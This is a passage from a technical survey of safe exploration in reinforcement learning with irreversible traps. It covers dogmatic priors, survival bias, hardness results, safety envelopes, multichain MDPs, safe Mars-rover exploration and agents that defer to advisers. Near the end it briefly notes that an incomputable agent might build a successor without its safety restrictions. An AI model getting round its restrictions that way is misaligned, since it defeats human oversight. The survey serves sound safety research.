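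An agent with such a prior can keep playing any slot machine that pays something. In a game that rewards guessing bits correctly, it can settle for getting a third of them right, although tossing a coin would get half. It may stop following π only when the reward it expects from π becomes so low that it has little to lose. An agent that cares only about the next reward is also immune, because threats about the distant future don't affect it.

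Leike and Hutter note, however, that a prior containing only communicating MDPs cannot have this effect if the agent's effective horizon grows without limit. The agent can eventually recover from a departure in any of these environments, and a temporary loss of reward matters little when the horizon is long enough. The dogmatic prior therefore depends on including environments with traps, even if the true environment has none.

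A prior that is dogmatic about a simple policy, such as doing nothing, can be fairly simple itself, so dogmatic priors are hard to exclude as contrived. Leike and Hutter measure how contrived such a prior is by the length of the program needed to translate between the old prior's programming language and the new one's. Apart from the description of the old language, expressing the new one takes about as many bits as describing π and ε. Translating in the other direction takes only log₂(1/ε) bits, or 10 bits for ε = 1/1,024. Leike and Hutter consider dogmatic priors unnatural but have no general definition of a natural one.

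The theorem shows that the definition of Bayes-optimality does not exclude dogmatic priors, but it does not show that they are common. The agent's fear may also be correct, since its observations fit both a world where disobedience is fatal and one where it is harmless. Forcing the agent to explore would reveal which world it is in, but would destroy the agent if disobedience is fatal.

### What an agent learns by surviving

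The dogmatic agent keeps its fear because it never takes the risk. An agent that does take risks can lose a justified fear, because it observes only the outcomes it survives. Martin, Everitt and Hutter study this in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), using a model in which death means the agent receives no more observations. The probabilities of the possible next observations may add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that the agent dies.

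They prove that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, this is equivalent to entering an absorbing state, which it can never leave and where every reward is 0, because in both cases the future adds nothing to the total. Death then resembles the machine that stops for good, but whether it is bad depends on whether the rewards for staying alive are positive or negative. Suppose an agent knows its environment and earns 0.5 per step while alive. It avoids certain death, which is worth 0. If a designer subtracts 1 from every reward, staying alive is worth −0.5 per step and death is still worth 0, so the agent seeks death. In an ordinary MDP, the subtraction would not change the agent's behaviour, because it would also lower the reward in the stopped state.

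To study what an agent learns from surviving, Martin and colleagues compare a risky environment with a safe one that is identical except that the agent cannot die. Each time the agent survives a step that has probability *L* of death in the risky environment, the odds that it is in the risky environment rather than the safe one are multiplied by 1 − *L*. For example, if the agent begins with even odds and the risky environment has a 1 per cent chance of death at every step, the odds fall to about 0.37 to 1 after it survives 100 steps.

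| Steps survived | Probability of the risky environment | Estimated risk of death at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 27% | 0.27% |
| 500 | 0.65% | 0.0065% |

If the environment is risky, the true risk stays at 1 per cent. Only death would be evidence that the environment is risky, and the agent cannot learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk of the actions it takes tends to zero in any computable environment, however dangerous.

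Survival is evidence of safety, which weakens this objection to Bayes-optimality. If 1,000 agents start in each environment, all 1,000 in the safe one and about seven in the risky one are still alive after 500 steps. The survivors' estimate of a 0.65 per cent chance that their environment is risky is therefore right on average, and it misleads only the seven. A Bayes-optimal agent also takes the possibility of being misled into account before it starts. Suppose it can choose between a safe action that gives 0.5 per step and a risky one that gives 1, with the odds in the table and γ = 0.999. Always taking the risky action is worth about 0.545, so the agent takes it. In the risky environment that policy is worth only 0.09, and the agent grows more confident that it is safe until it dies, after about 100 steps on average. If the prior had put the danger too low, nothing the agent experienced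 while alive would have corrected it.

The agent keeps any fear it does not test. Martin and colleagues give the example of a cliff where jumping means certain death and staying put is perfectly safe. AIXI never jumps, so its survival gives it no reason to think that jumping is safe. It becomes confident that it will survive, but only because it expects not to jump.

### The difficulty of finding the best policy

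A good prior helps only if the agent can compute how to act on it. When no hypothesis contains a trap, posterior sampling comes close to Bayes-optimal performance as γ approaches 1. Kosoy notes that it runs in polynomial time if the prior is an explicit list of small MDPs. With traps, posterior sampling is no longer close to Bayes-optimal, because the agent tends to enter one eventually.

Kosoy publicly asked whether some other efficient algorithm could solve the problem, both for random environments and for deterministic ones. An answer largely settled the question by showing that the problem is NP-hard even if every hypothesis is deterministic, and that it is also NP-hard to approximate the best value to an accuracy finer than about one divided by the number of hypotheses.

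The 3SAT puzzle from the discussion of unichain MDPs shows why. Each hypothesis corresponds to one clause of the puzzle, and all hypotheses are equally likely. The agent sets the variables one at a time by pressing "true" or "false". As soon as a choice satisfies the true hypothesis's clause, the machine enters a permanent mode with a reward of 1. If the agent sets every variable without satisfying that clause, the machine enters a permanent mode with a reward of 0.

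Until one of these things happens, the agent sees only which variable comes next, so a deterministic policy amounts to a single assignment of true or false to each variable. Its expected long-run reward is the fraction of clauses that this assignment satisfies. With *m* clauses, the best value is 1 if the puzzle has a solution and at most 1 − 1/*m* if it does not. An efficient method for calculating this value with an error of less than 1/(2*m*) would therefore solve 3SAT. A theorem of Johan Håstad implies that, if P ≠ NP, no efficient method can always find a policy even within 0.12 of the best.

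The problem is hard because failure is permanent. If the machine restarted after a failure, the agent could press "true" for every variable on the first run and "false" for every variable on the second. Whatever the clause is, at least one of these runs satisfies it, so the agent would need at most two attempts.

Kosoy also claims that even checking whether a prior is learnable is NP-hard, and the same example supports this. An agent that knew the clause could always satisfy it and earn 1 per step. The Bayesian regret can therefore tend to zero only if a single assignment satisfies every clause, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is the 3SAT problem.

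### The expanding safety envelope

Kosoy responds by looking for a kind of learnable prior that can be recognised efficiently. In her proposal, the expanding safety envelope, each hypothesis comes with a list of state–action pairs that are safe if the hypothesis is true. Every pair on the list must pass her test for traps, and for every state the list must include at least one action that is optimal for all γ close enough to 1.

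1. It finds the pairs that are on the lists of all the hypotheses it still considers possible.
2. It chooses at random among these actions until it settles into a set of states that it keeps revisiting. If it reaches a state with no such action, the method fails.
3. It learns where the actions it has been taking lead, and rules out the hypotheses that predicted something else.
4. It returns to the first step. With fewer hypotheses left, more pairs may be on all the lists.

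The agent stops when it has found enough safe actions to identify an optimal policy, or when another round adds nothing. For example, the machine in worlds A and B could have a third, harmless button that lights a lamp, red in world A and green in world B. The lamp button is on both worlds' lists, along with *a* in world A and *b* in world B, so at first the agent can press only the lamp button. If the lamp turns red, the agent rules out world B, knows that *a* is safe, and presses it from then on. Without the lamp button, the lists would have no action in common and the method would fail at once.

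A designer can predict these outcomes before the agent acts by calculating, for each hypothesis, the sets of states in which the agent might settle, what it would learn there, and which actions it could then add. Kosoy argues that the designer never has to track more sets than there are states, so this check is efficient, unlike a general test of learnability.

The method is more cautious than Bayes-optimality because it ignores how probable each hypothesis is. Suppose the agent with the safe button *c* and the untried button *d* gives the good world a 90 per cent probability. Button *d* is not on the list for the bad world, so the agent keeps pressing *c* and earns 0.5 per step, although pressing *d* has an expected reward of 0.9. Kosoy accepts that the method is not Bayes-optimal and describes its principle as optimism about uncertainty that can be resolved with little loss and pessimism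 about uncertainty that would take a large loss to resolve. Algorithms such as UCRL2 are optimistic about both.

The proposal is a sketch, and Kosoy left open what regret bounds it would satisfy. She also asked, if it fails on the whole prior, how to find the most probable subset of hypotheses on which it works. Her question about the hardness of Bayes-optimality has been answered, but the search for a good, efficient substitute continued, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* still listed traps among the unsolved problems in 2023. Kosoy has also sketched an agent that searches its own beliefs for simple regularities, such as a rule that separates safe actions from dangerous ones.

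The safety lists are a form of prior knowledge. The agent never tests whether an action on every list is safe before taking it, so if every hypothesis wrongly lists the same action as safe, the agent can enter a trap in the first round.

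## Telling the learner which moves can be undone

Kosoy's safety lists require a designer to know which actions are safe in each possible world. Yu and Heidt instead give the agent a transition graph, which lists the states that each action can lead to from each state. The agent does not know the transition probabilities or the rewards. Their algorithms apply to every finite multichain MDP, the most general class. They argue that this class covers essentially every real system with irrevocable decisions, and that the key to solving such problems is to find the regions where an agent can settle.

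### A crater with no way out

Suppose a rover can be in four places. The camp and the rim are on a plateau, and the floor and the cave are in a crater that the rover cannot climb out of.

| Place | Action | Leads to | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camp | wait | camp | 0.6 |
| Camp | walk | rim | 0 |
| Rim | return | camp | 2 |
| Rim | descend | floor | 10 |
| Floor | enter | cave | 0 |
| Cave | wait | cave | 0.2 |
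| Cave | leave | floor | 1 |

A rover that walks back and forth between camp and rim averages a reward of 1 per step, which is better than waiting at the camp. In the crater, it can average at most 0.5, by going in and out of the cave. Descending is the only irreversible choice, and it is a trap despite its reward of 10.

The theory of multichain MDPs finds the best policy with two equations. The first is the gain equation from the discussion of traps, in which g\*(s) is the highest expected g\* of the next state that any action offers. The second, the reward equation, is

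g\*(s) + h(s) = the maximum, over the actions that attain the maximum in the gain equation, of the reward plus the expected h of the next state

Here h(s), like the bias, measures the advantage of starting in state *s*. The equations are nested because the reward equation includes only actions that preserve the best achievable average.

In the example, g\* is 1 on the plateau and 0.5 in the crater. At the rim, returning leads to a gain of 1 and descending to a gain of 0.5, so the gain equation rules out descending. Everywhere else, all actions preserve the gain. The reward equation then holds with h = 0 at the camp, 1 at the rim, 0 on the floor and 0.5 in the cave. At the camp, for instance, the left side is 1 + 0, and the right side is the larger of 0.6 + 0 for waiting and 0 + 1 for walking, so the rover should walk.

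If the reward equation considered every action, the two equations would also have false solutions. One of them has a gain of 5 on the plateau and 0.5 in the crater, with h = 0, 5, 0 and 0.5. At the rim, the reward equation then reads 5 + 5 = 10 + 0, with the maximum at "descend". The gain of 5 corresponds to collecting the 10 on every second step, although the rover can descend only once. A rover that acted on this equation would descend, have less total reward after 19 steps than a rover that returned to the camp, and then fall behind by another 0.5 per step on average.

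In this false solution, returning attains the maximum in the gain equation but descending attains it in the reward equation, so no single policy attains both. Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs*, prove that a solution of the looser pair also solves the nested pair exactly when a single policy attains both maxima.

### Bather's decomposition

To use these equations, an agent has to know which regions it can settle in. Bather's decomposition finds them all from the transition graph alone. It starts with the groups of mutually reachable states that no action leads out of. In the example, the crater is the only one. It then removes these groups, along with any states from which the agent is bound to end up in them, and deletes every action that could lead out of the remaining states. This deletes "descend" and leaves the camp and the rim, which can still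 reach each other. They form a region one level higher. In a larger MDP, the procedure repeats until no states remain.

Yu and Heidt restate two useful properties of these regions. Under any stationary policy, each recurrent class lies inside one region, and for each region, some policy makes the whole region recurrent. An agent can therefore settle only inside a region, and it can settle in any region it can reach. States outside the regions are transient under every policy.

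The levels depend only on the exits, so the crater would still be on the lowest level even if it gave a reward of 5 per step and descending were the right choice.

### Deciding where to stay

If the agent uses only actions that cannot leave a region, that region is a communicating MDP, and existing learning methods work in it. The basic algorithm of Yu and Heidt builds on this:

1. It applies Bather's decomposition to the graph.
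2. It learns the best average reward in each region, using only actions that stay inside.
3. It decides for each region whether to stay or leave, by solving a stopping problem.
4. It combines these decisions into one policy for the whole MDP.

The last three steps run at the same time, with each using the latest estimates from the others.

In step 2, the agent keeps a table of values Q(s, a), one for each state and action. After taking action *a* in state *s*, receiving reward R and arriving in s′, it makes the change

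Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [R − f(Q) + max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

where α is a step size that shrinks over time and f(Q) is the current estimate of the region's gain. This is a form of Q-learning, a standard method that does not need to estimate transition probabilities.

The stopping problem in step 3 reduces each region to a single state. In each state, the agent can either stop and receive the region's estimated gain as a one-time reward, or take an exit action for no reward and choose again in whichever region it reaches. Stopping on the plateau gives 1, while descending leads to the crater, where stopping gives 0.5, so the agent stays on the plateau.

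Leaving can also be a calculated risk. Suppose that "descend" led with probability 0.7 to another crater with a gain of 1.5, and otherwise to the original one. Descending would be worth 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.2, so the agent should go. The gain equation expresses this comparison. Exit actions can't keep the agent on the same level forever, so it always stops eventually.

If the agent decides to stay in a region, it follows the best policy it has learned for that region. If it decides to leave, it travels to the state with the chosen exit and takes that exit.

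Yu and Heidt prove that the estimated gain of every state converges to the optimal gain with probability 1, and that after some finite time every policy the algorithm produces is gain-optimal from every state. The optimal gain in the crater is still only 0.5, so a policy can be optimal there without getting the rover out.

The basic algorithm ignores rewards on the way to an exit because they do not affect the gain. In one of Yu and Heidt's examples, an agent can go straight to the exit and lose *K*, or take a detour and earn 2. Both routes lead to the same long-run average, so the algorithm may take the direct one however large *K* is. They therefore add two extensions: one approximately solves both optimality equations, and the other looks for policies with a nearly optimal bias.

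The basic algorithm and its two extensions were tested on 100 randomly generated multichain MDPs. The basic algorithm's policies were gain-optimal from about 96 per cent of states, the highest share of the three, but collected much less reward before reaching their long-run behaviour. The extensions' policies collected more reward in that early phase but were gain-optimal from slightly fewer states.

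### What the graph leaves unknown

These guarantees cover the policy that the agent eventually learns, not the rewards it loses while learning. The algorithm cannot certify when its policy has become optimal. It also needs repeated samples of every relevant action, including exits. A rover has to enter the crater to learn that its gain is 0.5, and it cannot then return to the plateau to use this knowledge. Yu and Heidt therefore allow the data to come from a simulator or from several trajectories, possibly of different agents. In their experiments, the algorithms repeatedly swept through all the state–action pairs, which an agent limited to a single trajectory could not do.

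A graph helps such an agent in worlds A and B, because the arrows show which button leads to the stopped state and the agent can avoid that button from the start. But the graph does not help the agent choose between the safe button *c* and the untried button *d*, because the good and bad worlds have identical graphs and differ only in the reward after *d*. The regret bound of *T*/4 therefore still holds.

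If an agent starts inside one of Bather's regions, it could remove every action that might leave the region and run an algorithm such as UCRL2 on what is left. Its regret against the best policy that stays in the region would then be sublinear. This would keep the agent from falling into the crater, but also from going there if the crater gave a reward of 5 per step.

The graph also doesn't distinguish likely transitions from unlikely ones. Suppose each walk from the camp to the rim had a one-in-a-million chance of dropping the rover into the crater. Walking would become an exit, and the optimal policy at the camp would be to wait there forever at 0.6 per step. A rover that kept walking would earn 1 per step for about two million steps on average before dropping to 0.5 per step.

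Yu and Heidt consider it natural to assume that the learner knows the graph when it works in a simulator, since the code may list the possible next states even if their probabilities are hard to compute. They suggest that an agent could otherwise learn the graph through persistent exploration. But an agent that cannot restart could get trapped while exploring, which is the problem that knowing the graph was meant to avoid.

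### Knowing more, or sampling freely

Other recent results on multichain MDPs assume a different kind of knowledge. Zurek and Chen assume that the whole model is known, including the probabilities and rewards. The agent then has nothing to learn by trial and error, and the only problem is how long it takes to compute a good policy. They separate the problem of steering towards the best region from the problem of doing well inside it:

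loss of gain ≤ (gain-dropping time) × (largest drop in g\* from one action) + (error in the reward equation)

The gain-dropping time is the expected number of times, from the worst starting state, that the policy takes an action that lowers the optimal gain, which is the best achievable average reward. For a rover that descends, the gain-dropping time is 1 and the drop is 0.5. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and every such action lowers the optimal gain by at least Δ, the gain-dropping time is at most 1/Δ, because the total drop cannot exceed 1. The gain-dropping time is zero when the optimal gain is the same in every state.

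Zurek and Chen use this quantity to obtain faster planning methods. Lee and Ryu's earlier method had a guarantee only once it had run long enough to avoid every gain-dropping action. The new bounds also apply before that point.

Lee and Ryu's 2026 policy gradient method uses a generative model, a simulator that can sample the result of any action in any state. It doesn't need the probabilities or the graph. The method gives every action a probability of at least α. All the policies it considers then have the same recurrent states, so the agent can identify these states by running long simulations and checking which ones recur.

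This has a serious drawback when there are avoidable traps, because a rover that always has some chance of descending from the rim eventually does so, and its long-run average is then at most 0.5. Lee and Ryu guarantee a result close to the best among policies that give every action a positive probability. In the rover example, a policy with a gain of 0.5 meets this standard even from the camp, where the optimal gain is 1.

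The two test problems avoid this drawback because policies of the permitted kind can come arbitrarily close to the true optimum. In one, a ten-state problem called Toll Collector, the unavoidable loss is 2α/(1 + α), or about 0.18 for α = 0.1 and 0.002 for α = 0.001.

### Keeping a way home

A rover on Mars has neither a complete model nor a second life. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel propose that such an agent should explore only where it will probably be able to return. The agent has a prior belief about how the environment works and updates it after every step. A policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy such that, when a recall comes at a random time,

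probability of getting home from wherever the agent is ≥ δ

This probability averages over both the agent's belief and chance in the environment. In a communicating MDP, every policy passes the test because a way back always exists.

The simpler approach of labelling each state or action as safe or unsafe does not work, because the risk also depends on how often the agent visits the state or takes the action. If a bridge has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing under the rover at each crossing, the rover has a 90 per cent chance of completing one return trip but only a 36 per cent chance of completing ten.

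The same return policy also has to work across the worlds the agent considers possible. Suppose the rover knows that either the upper or the lower path leads home and the other is a dead end, but not which is which. A way home exists in both cases, but if the rover considers them equally likely, its chance of getting home is only one half.

The agent also cannot plan with average transition probabilities. Suppose a gate on a rover's way home is either always open, with probability 0.9, or always locked. In the average model, each attempt to pass succeeds with probability 0.9, so a rover that keeps trying is certain to get through eventually. In reality, trying a locked gate again does not help, and the rover's chance of getting home is 0.9.

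Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard. Their algorithm therefore uses a stricter condition that is easy to check. It plans with the average model but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. If a move has probability *p* of always working and otherwise never works, the penalty is 2p(1 − p) per attempt. At the gate this is 0.18, and the average model predicts 1.11 attempts, so the total penalty is 0.2. The algorithm therefore puts the rover's chance of getting home at 0.8, which is a cautious estimate.

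At each step, the algorithm finds the best return policy under this condition. It then looks for the policy that explores most effectively while keeping the estimated chance of return at or above δ. After one action, the agent updates its beliefs and plans again.

The main test simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily get stuck in a crater. After 15,000 steps, uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, had fallen by the following amounts.

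| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| None | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that planned with the uncorrected average model did as badly, even when it was required to have a 98 per cent chance of getting back. Accepting more risk helped up to a point, but a rover that had to be certain of getting back could not explore at all.

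The 98 per cent applies to each plan, not to the whole expedition, because the algorithm takes the rover's current position as the new home each time it plans. If fifty successive plans each carried an independent 2 per cent risk of getting stuck, the total risk would be 64 per cent. A designer who wants a safe expedition would need a much stricter limit per plan, or a fixed home.

Safety and the ability to return are also separate requirements. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tests each one alone on a smaller area of Mars. A rover that avoided unsafe moves but did not plan for its return soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. Another only had to have a way back, and its model wrongly treated every place as reachable. A rover with both requirements explored more than 80 per cent of the area it could reach safely.

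All of this depends on the prior. Moldovan and Abbeel based theirs on satellite measurements of the terrain, and assumed that the rover could measure slopes from a distance before driving onto them. Those distant measurements play the same role as the warning lamp. If the prior didn't allow for soft sand that looks like firm ground, the algorithm could report a 98 per cent chance of return for a route where the rover would sink.

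## Asking an adviser before a risky action

A designer who gives an agent a transition graph, or a prior about slopes and sand, has to foresee which facts will matter. Kosoy argues that this is often a poor way to pass on what people know about danger, because that knowledge is complex, partly intuitive and hard to formalise. The agent could instead call on an adviser, a person or trusted program that acts in its place or shows it what to do. For example, a surgeon could not list every cut that would kill a patient, but can take over when a robot is unsure.

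If the agent asks at every step, the adviser makes every decision. The theorems therefore bound both the reward the agent loses and the number of times it asks, and they show that it can ask less and less often.

### Delegating a single action

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent has one extra action, which is to delegate. The adviser then chooses an ordinary action, which has the same effect as if the agent had chosen it, and the agent sees both the choice and the next state. Kosoy calls the adviser ε-sane if, in every state,

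- it never takes an action that enters a trap, and
- it has a probability of more than ε of taking an action that is optimal for all γ close enough to 1.

An ε-sane adviser can perform poorly. If no action leads into a trap, as with a row of slot machines, an adviser who chooses at random is ε-sane for a small enough ε. An agent that always delegated to this adviser would lose a fixed share of the reward forever, so the agent has to do more than copy the adviser.

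The agent knows the rewards and starts with *N* equally likely hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes the transition probabilities and the adviser's behaviour, and the adviser is ε-sane in all of them.

1. At the start of each interval of *M* steps, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and adopts an optimal policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action in the current state according to every remaining hypothesis. If so, it takes the action. If not, it delegates.
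3. It updates its beliefs on what it sees, including the adviser's choices, and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

The check in step 2 is enough to keep the agent out of traps as long as the true hypothesis remains. Any action the adviser might take is safe, because the adviser never enters traps. The agent can infer what the adviser would do in a state where it has never asked, so the rule is looser than Cohen and colleagues' description, in which the agent takes only actions that it has seen the adviser take in the same state.

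In worlds A and B, one button stops the machine for good, but the agent doesn't know which one. The agent might draw world A and want to press *a*, but it delegates because the adviser would never press *a* in world B. The adviser presses *a*, which rules out world B, and the agent presses *a* by itself from then on. One delegation reduces the regret from at least *T*/2 in one of the worlds to zero in both.

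The choice between the safe button *c* and the untried button *d* takes longer to settle, and it shows why the adviser must sometimes act optimally. In the bad world, the adviser always presses *c*. In the good world, pressing *c* is wasteful but not a trap, so suppose the adviser presses it nine times out of ten and *d* otherwise. Whenever the agent draws the good world, its best action is *d*, which is untried, so it has to delegate. If the world is good, the adviser presses *d* after about ten delegations on average, and the machine switches to the better mode. Each time the adviser presses *c*, the odds of the good world fall by a tenth. With even odds at the start and η = 1 per cent, the agent discards the good world after 44 such presses. If the world is good, the chance of this mistake is about 1 per cent. If the adviser never pressed *d* in either world, the agent could not tell the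 two worlds apart from the adviser's choices.

### How often the agent has to delegate

The agent delegates only when the remaining hypotheses disagree about what the adviser might do, so each delegation provides information of at least order ηε. The agent has only ln *N* to learn in total, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln *N*/(ηε).

The full regret bound, averaged over the hypotheses, is

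scaled regret ≤ C × [ηN + τ/M + √((1 − γ)M ln N / η) + ((1 − γ)M ln N / η²) × (1/ε + A)]

Here C is a constant, A is the number of actions, and τ, which is related to the bias span, measures how much reward can be lost to a recoverable error. The term ηN accounts for the chance of discarding the true hypothesis, and τ/M accounts for the reward lost by ending each interval in an unfavorable state. The square-root term comes from acting on wrong hypotheses, and the last term comes from delegating.

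A small η protects the true hypothesis but makes the agent delegate more. Kosoy balances the terms by letting η shrink as (1 − γ)^(1/4) and *M* grow as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). The bound on scaled regret is then of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4) with high probability. If the agent's horizon, 1/(1 − γ), becomes 10,000 times longer, the regret bound falls by a factor of 10 and the number of delegations grows by a factor of 10, so the share of steps on which the agent delegates falls by a factor of 1,000.

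The designer has to set η and *M* for a particular γ, so the agent cannot simply run for longer than planned. The regret bound for any single hypothesis grows roughly as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses, so a hundred times as many hypotheses make the bound about a thousand times larger.

### Recognising an unfamiliar state

Kosoy's method covers finitely many states, but a self-driving car never meets exactly the same situation twice. An agent with infinitely many states has to decide when the adviser's earlier answer applies to a new state.

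Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, score an agent by its chance of getting through *T* steps without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable error. They prove that, without further assumptions, if the number of requests for help grows more slowly than *T*, the agent is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the adviser never would.

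One example of their construction draws states at random between 0 and 1 and divides this range into 31,623 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk of at most 1 in 63,000. Which action is safe varies between sections without any pattern. Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 times learns about at most 3 per cent of the sections and has to guess in the rest. Each wrong guess carries little risk, but nearly half a million of them leave the agent with only about a 2 per cent chance of survival.

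The adviser's behaviour must therefore follow a pattern that the agent can learn. Plaut and colleagues assume that the adviser's policy belongs to a known class with finite VC dimension or Littlestone dimension, two standard measures of how varied the patterns in a class can be. For example, the class might consist of policies that brake above some fixed speed. This class has finite VC dimension, but to learn it the agent also needs the states to be random enough not to cluster at the hardest points.

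The other assumption, local generalisation, is that the adviser's answer in one state is nearly right in similar states. States are points in *n*-dimensional space. If the agent in state *s* does what the adviser would do in state *s′*, the added risk is at most *L* times the distance between *s* and *s′*. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably need the same treatment. The agent doesn't need to know *L*, but it must be able to measure how far the current state is from the states it has asked about.

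### Three reductions

In 2024, Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether such an agent could also collect high reward in an environment with traps. Plaut and colleagues answered this in their later paper on irreversible dynamics, which covers multichain MDPs with infinitely many states. They use three reductions, each turning a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

1. They begin with a standard algorithm that predicts the adviser's action and finds out after every prediction whether it was right. They change it to ask at random on about *k* of the *T* steps and to learn only from those answers. If the original makes *R* mistakes in *k* steps, the new one makes at most about *R* × *T*/*k* in *T* steps.
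2. Before acting on a prediction, the agent looks for an earlier state within a distance *r* in which the adviser took the predicted action. If there is none, it asks. A wrong action that passes this test adds at most *L* × *r* to the risk of catastrophe.
3. The same algorithm, unchanged, also collects nearly as much reward as the adviser in a multichain MDP. Its regret is at most *T* + 1 times its total added risk.

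The last step works because a mistake shifts the probabilities of the next state by at most *L* × *r*. In the worst case, the shifted probability leads to a trap and loses all remaining rewards, which total at most *T*. If the total shift over the run tends to zero as *T* grows, the regret grows more slowly than *T*.

Suppose the states are one-dimensional, *L* is 1 and *T* is a million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent asks at random about 32,000 times and makes about 32 wrong predictions. With *r* = 0.001, these add a total risk of about 0.032, so the regret is about 32,000, or 0.03 per step. In *n* dimensions, both the regret and the number of requests are of order

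T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

Plaut and colleagues point out that this is sublinear for every *n*, but barely so when *n* is large. By the same rough estimate, the loss per step falls to 0.01 after 10⁸ steps in one dimension but only after 10⁴⁴ steps in ten. An agent that learns only by asking has to ask questions across the whole space. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of questions needed.

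Plaut and colleagues' agent starts with "no prior knowledge" of the environment, but the distance measure contains much knowledge about danger. For example, a step to the left may be safe when a cliff is a metre away but fatal when it is a centimetre away. If the agent measures similarity by position alone, *L* is very large and the bound is useless. They reply that a better description of the situation would place these two states far apart. They also concede that measuring such distances perfectly amounts to detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly, which nobody can yet do.

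### Regret against the adviser

The regret in this theorem compares the agent with the adviser, starting from the same state, rather than with the best possible policy. If the agent makes a fatal mistake that the adviser avoids, the full loss counts as regret, but the agent can follow the adviser into a trap without incurring any.

An overcautious adviser also sets a low standard. Suppose the adviser always presses the safe button *c*, even in the good world. The agent learns to do the same and has zero regret relative to the adviser, although it gives up half the available reward forever. Kosoy's second condition excludes this adviser, and her regret bound compares the agent with the optimal policy. If the adviser is optimal, the two measures of regret are equal.

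Plaut and colleagues' algorithm does not use rewards, so its guarantee holds for every reward function at once. But without rewards, the agent cannot find out that it could do better than its adviser.

### An adviser for every computable environment

Cohen and colleagues drop states and distances altogether. Their agent, Mentee, considers every computable environment and a countable set of policies that the adviser might have. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its beliefs. It defers to the adviser with probability

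β = sum over m ≥ 1 and k < m of [1/(m²(m + 1))] × min(1, κV(m, k)/m)

where V(m, k) is the information that the agent expected, *k* steps ago, to gain from *m* steps under the adviser's control, and κ is a constant. The terms with *k* above zero let the adviser continue for several steps once it has begun. The leading factors add up to 1, so β is never larger than 1. The rule is almost the same as the one for Inq, the agent that sends itself on informative expeditions, except that here the adviser leads the expedition and the agent also learns about the adviser's policy.

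Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of Mentee deferring to the adviser tends to zero, for the same reason that Inq's exploration probability does. They also prove that in the long run Mentee's policy has at least as high a value as the adviser's, provided the horizon is bounded, as it is under geometric discounting. They don't give a rate of convergence for either result.

The guarantee compares Mentee with the adviser from the history that Mentee has reached, so earlier errors don't count against it. If Mentee gives the good world a probability of 60 per cent, then, like the Bayes-optimal agent, it presses the untried button *d* immediately, unless it happens to defer. In the bad world this is fatal, but the theorem still holds because the adviser could do no better afterwards. Kosoy's agent would have delegated, because it asks the adviser when an action might be unsafe, whereas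 Mentee asks when it expects to learn something. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that although Mentee's exploration is as safe as its adviser, the agent as a whole has no guarantee of safety.

Mentee ran on the same 10 × 10 grids of traps that caught Thompson sampling, Inq and BayesExp. The adviser knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. The reward dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. On average over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than the other three agents and its adviser, and it deferred to the adviser on 6.7 ± 2.5 per cent of steps. This supports the claim that a weak but safe adviser is enough for good performance, at least on a small grid where the adviser knows every trap.

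### Making the agent afraid of novelty

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, add the missing safety rule. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, for some large *L*. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects that trying anything new could gain it little but might lose it a lot. If it gives probability *p* to receiving −L for ever, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With *L* = 1,000, a probability of 0.2 per cent brings this bound down to −1, at which point the agent hands control to an adviser. It also hands over control at random times, less and less often, to learn from its advisers.

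The agent's prior covers all computable environments, including ones in which some event has terrible consequences the first time it happens. The prior gives these environments more weight when the event is simpler to describe. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if *L* is at least 2^(K + C), where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and C is a constant, the agent's own planning never causes the event before an adviser has caused it. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior uses a similar fear of terrible consequences to keep an agent on an arbitrary policy. Here the agent fears whatever is unprecedented, and the advisers can reduce that fear by setting precedents.

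The agent also does at least nearly as well as its best adviser from all but about T^(2/3) of its first *T* positions, ignoring a factor that grows more slowly than any power of *T*. It rarely defers in the long run, but it can take many steps to reach that point. With γ = 0.99, the theorem's schedule still gives an adviser control about 70 per cent of the time around step one million, and about 4 per cent around step 10¹². An event that takes 20 more bits to describe also requires an *L* about a million times larger, which makes the agent generally more timid. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent cannot tell good novelty from bad, so it may never achieve something that its advisers cannot. The ideal agent is also incomputable, and it might build a successor without these restrictions.

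### Trial runs instead of advice

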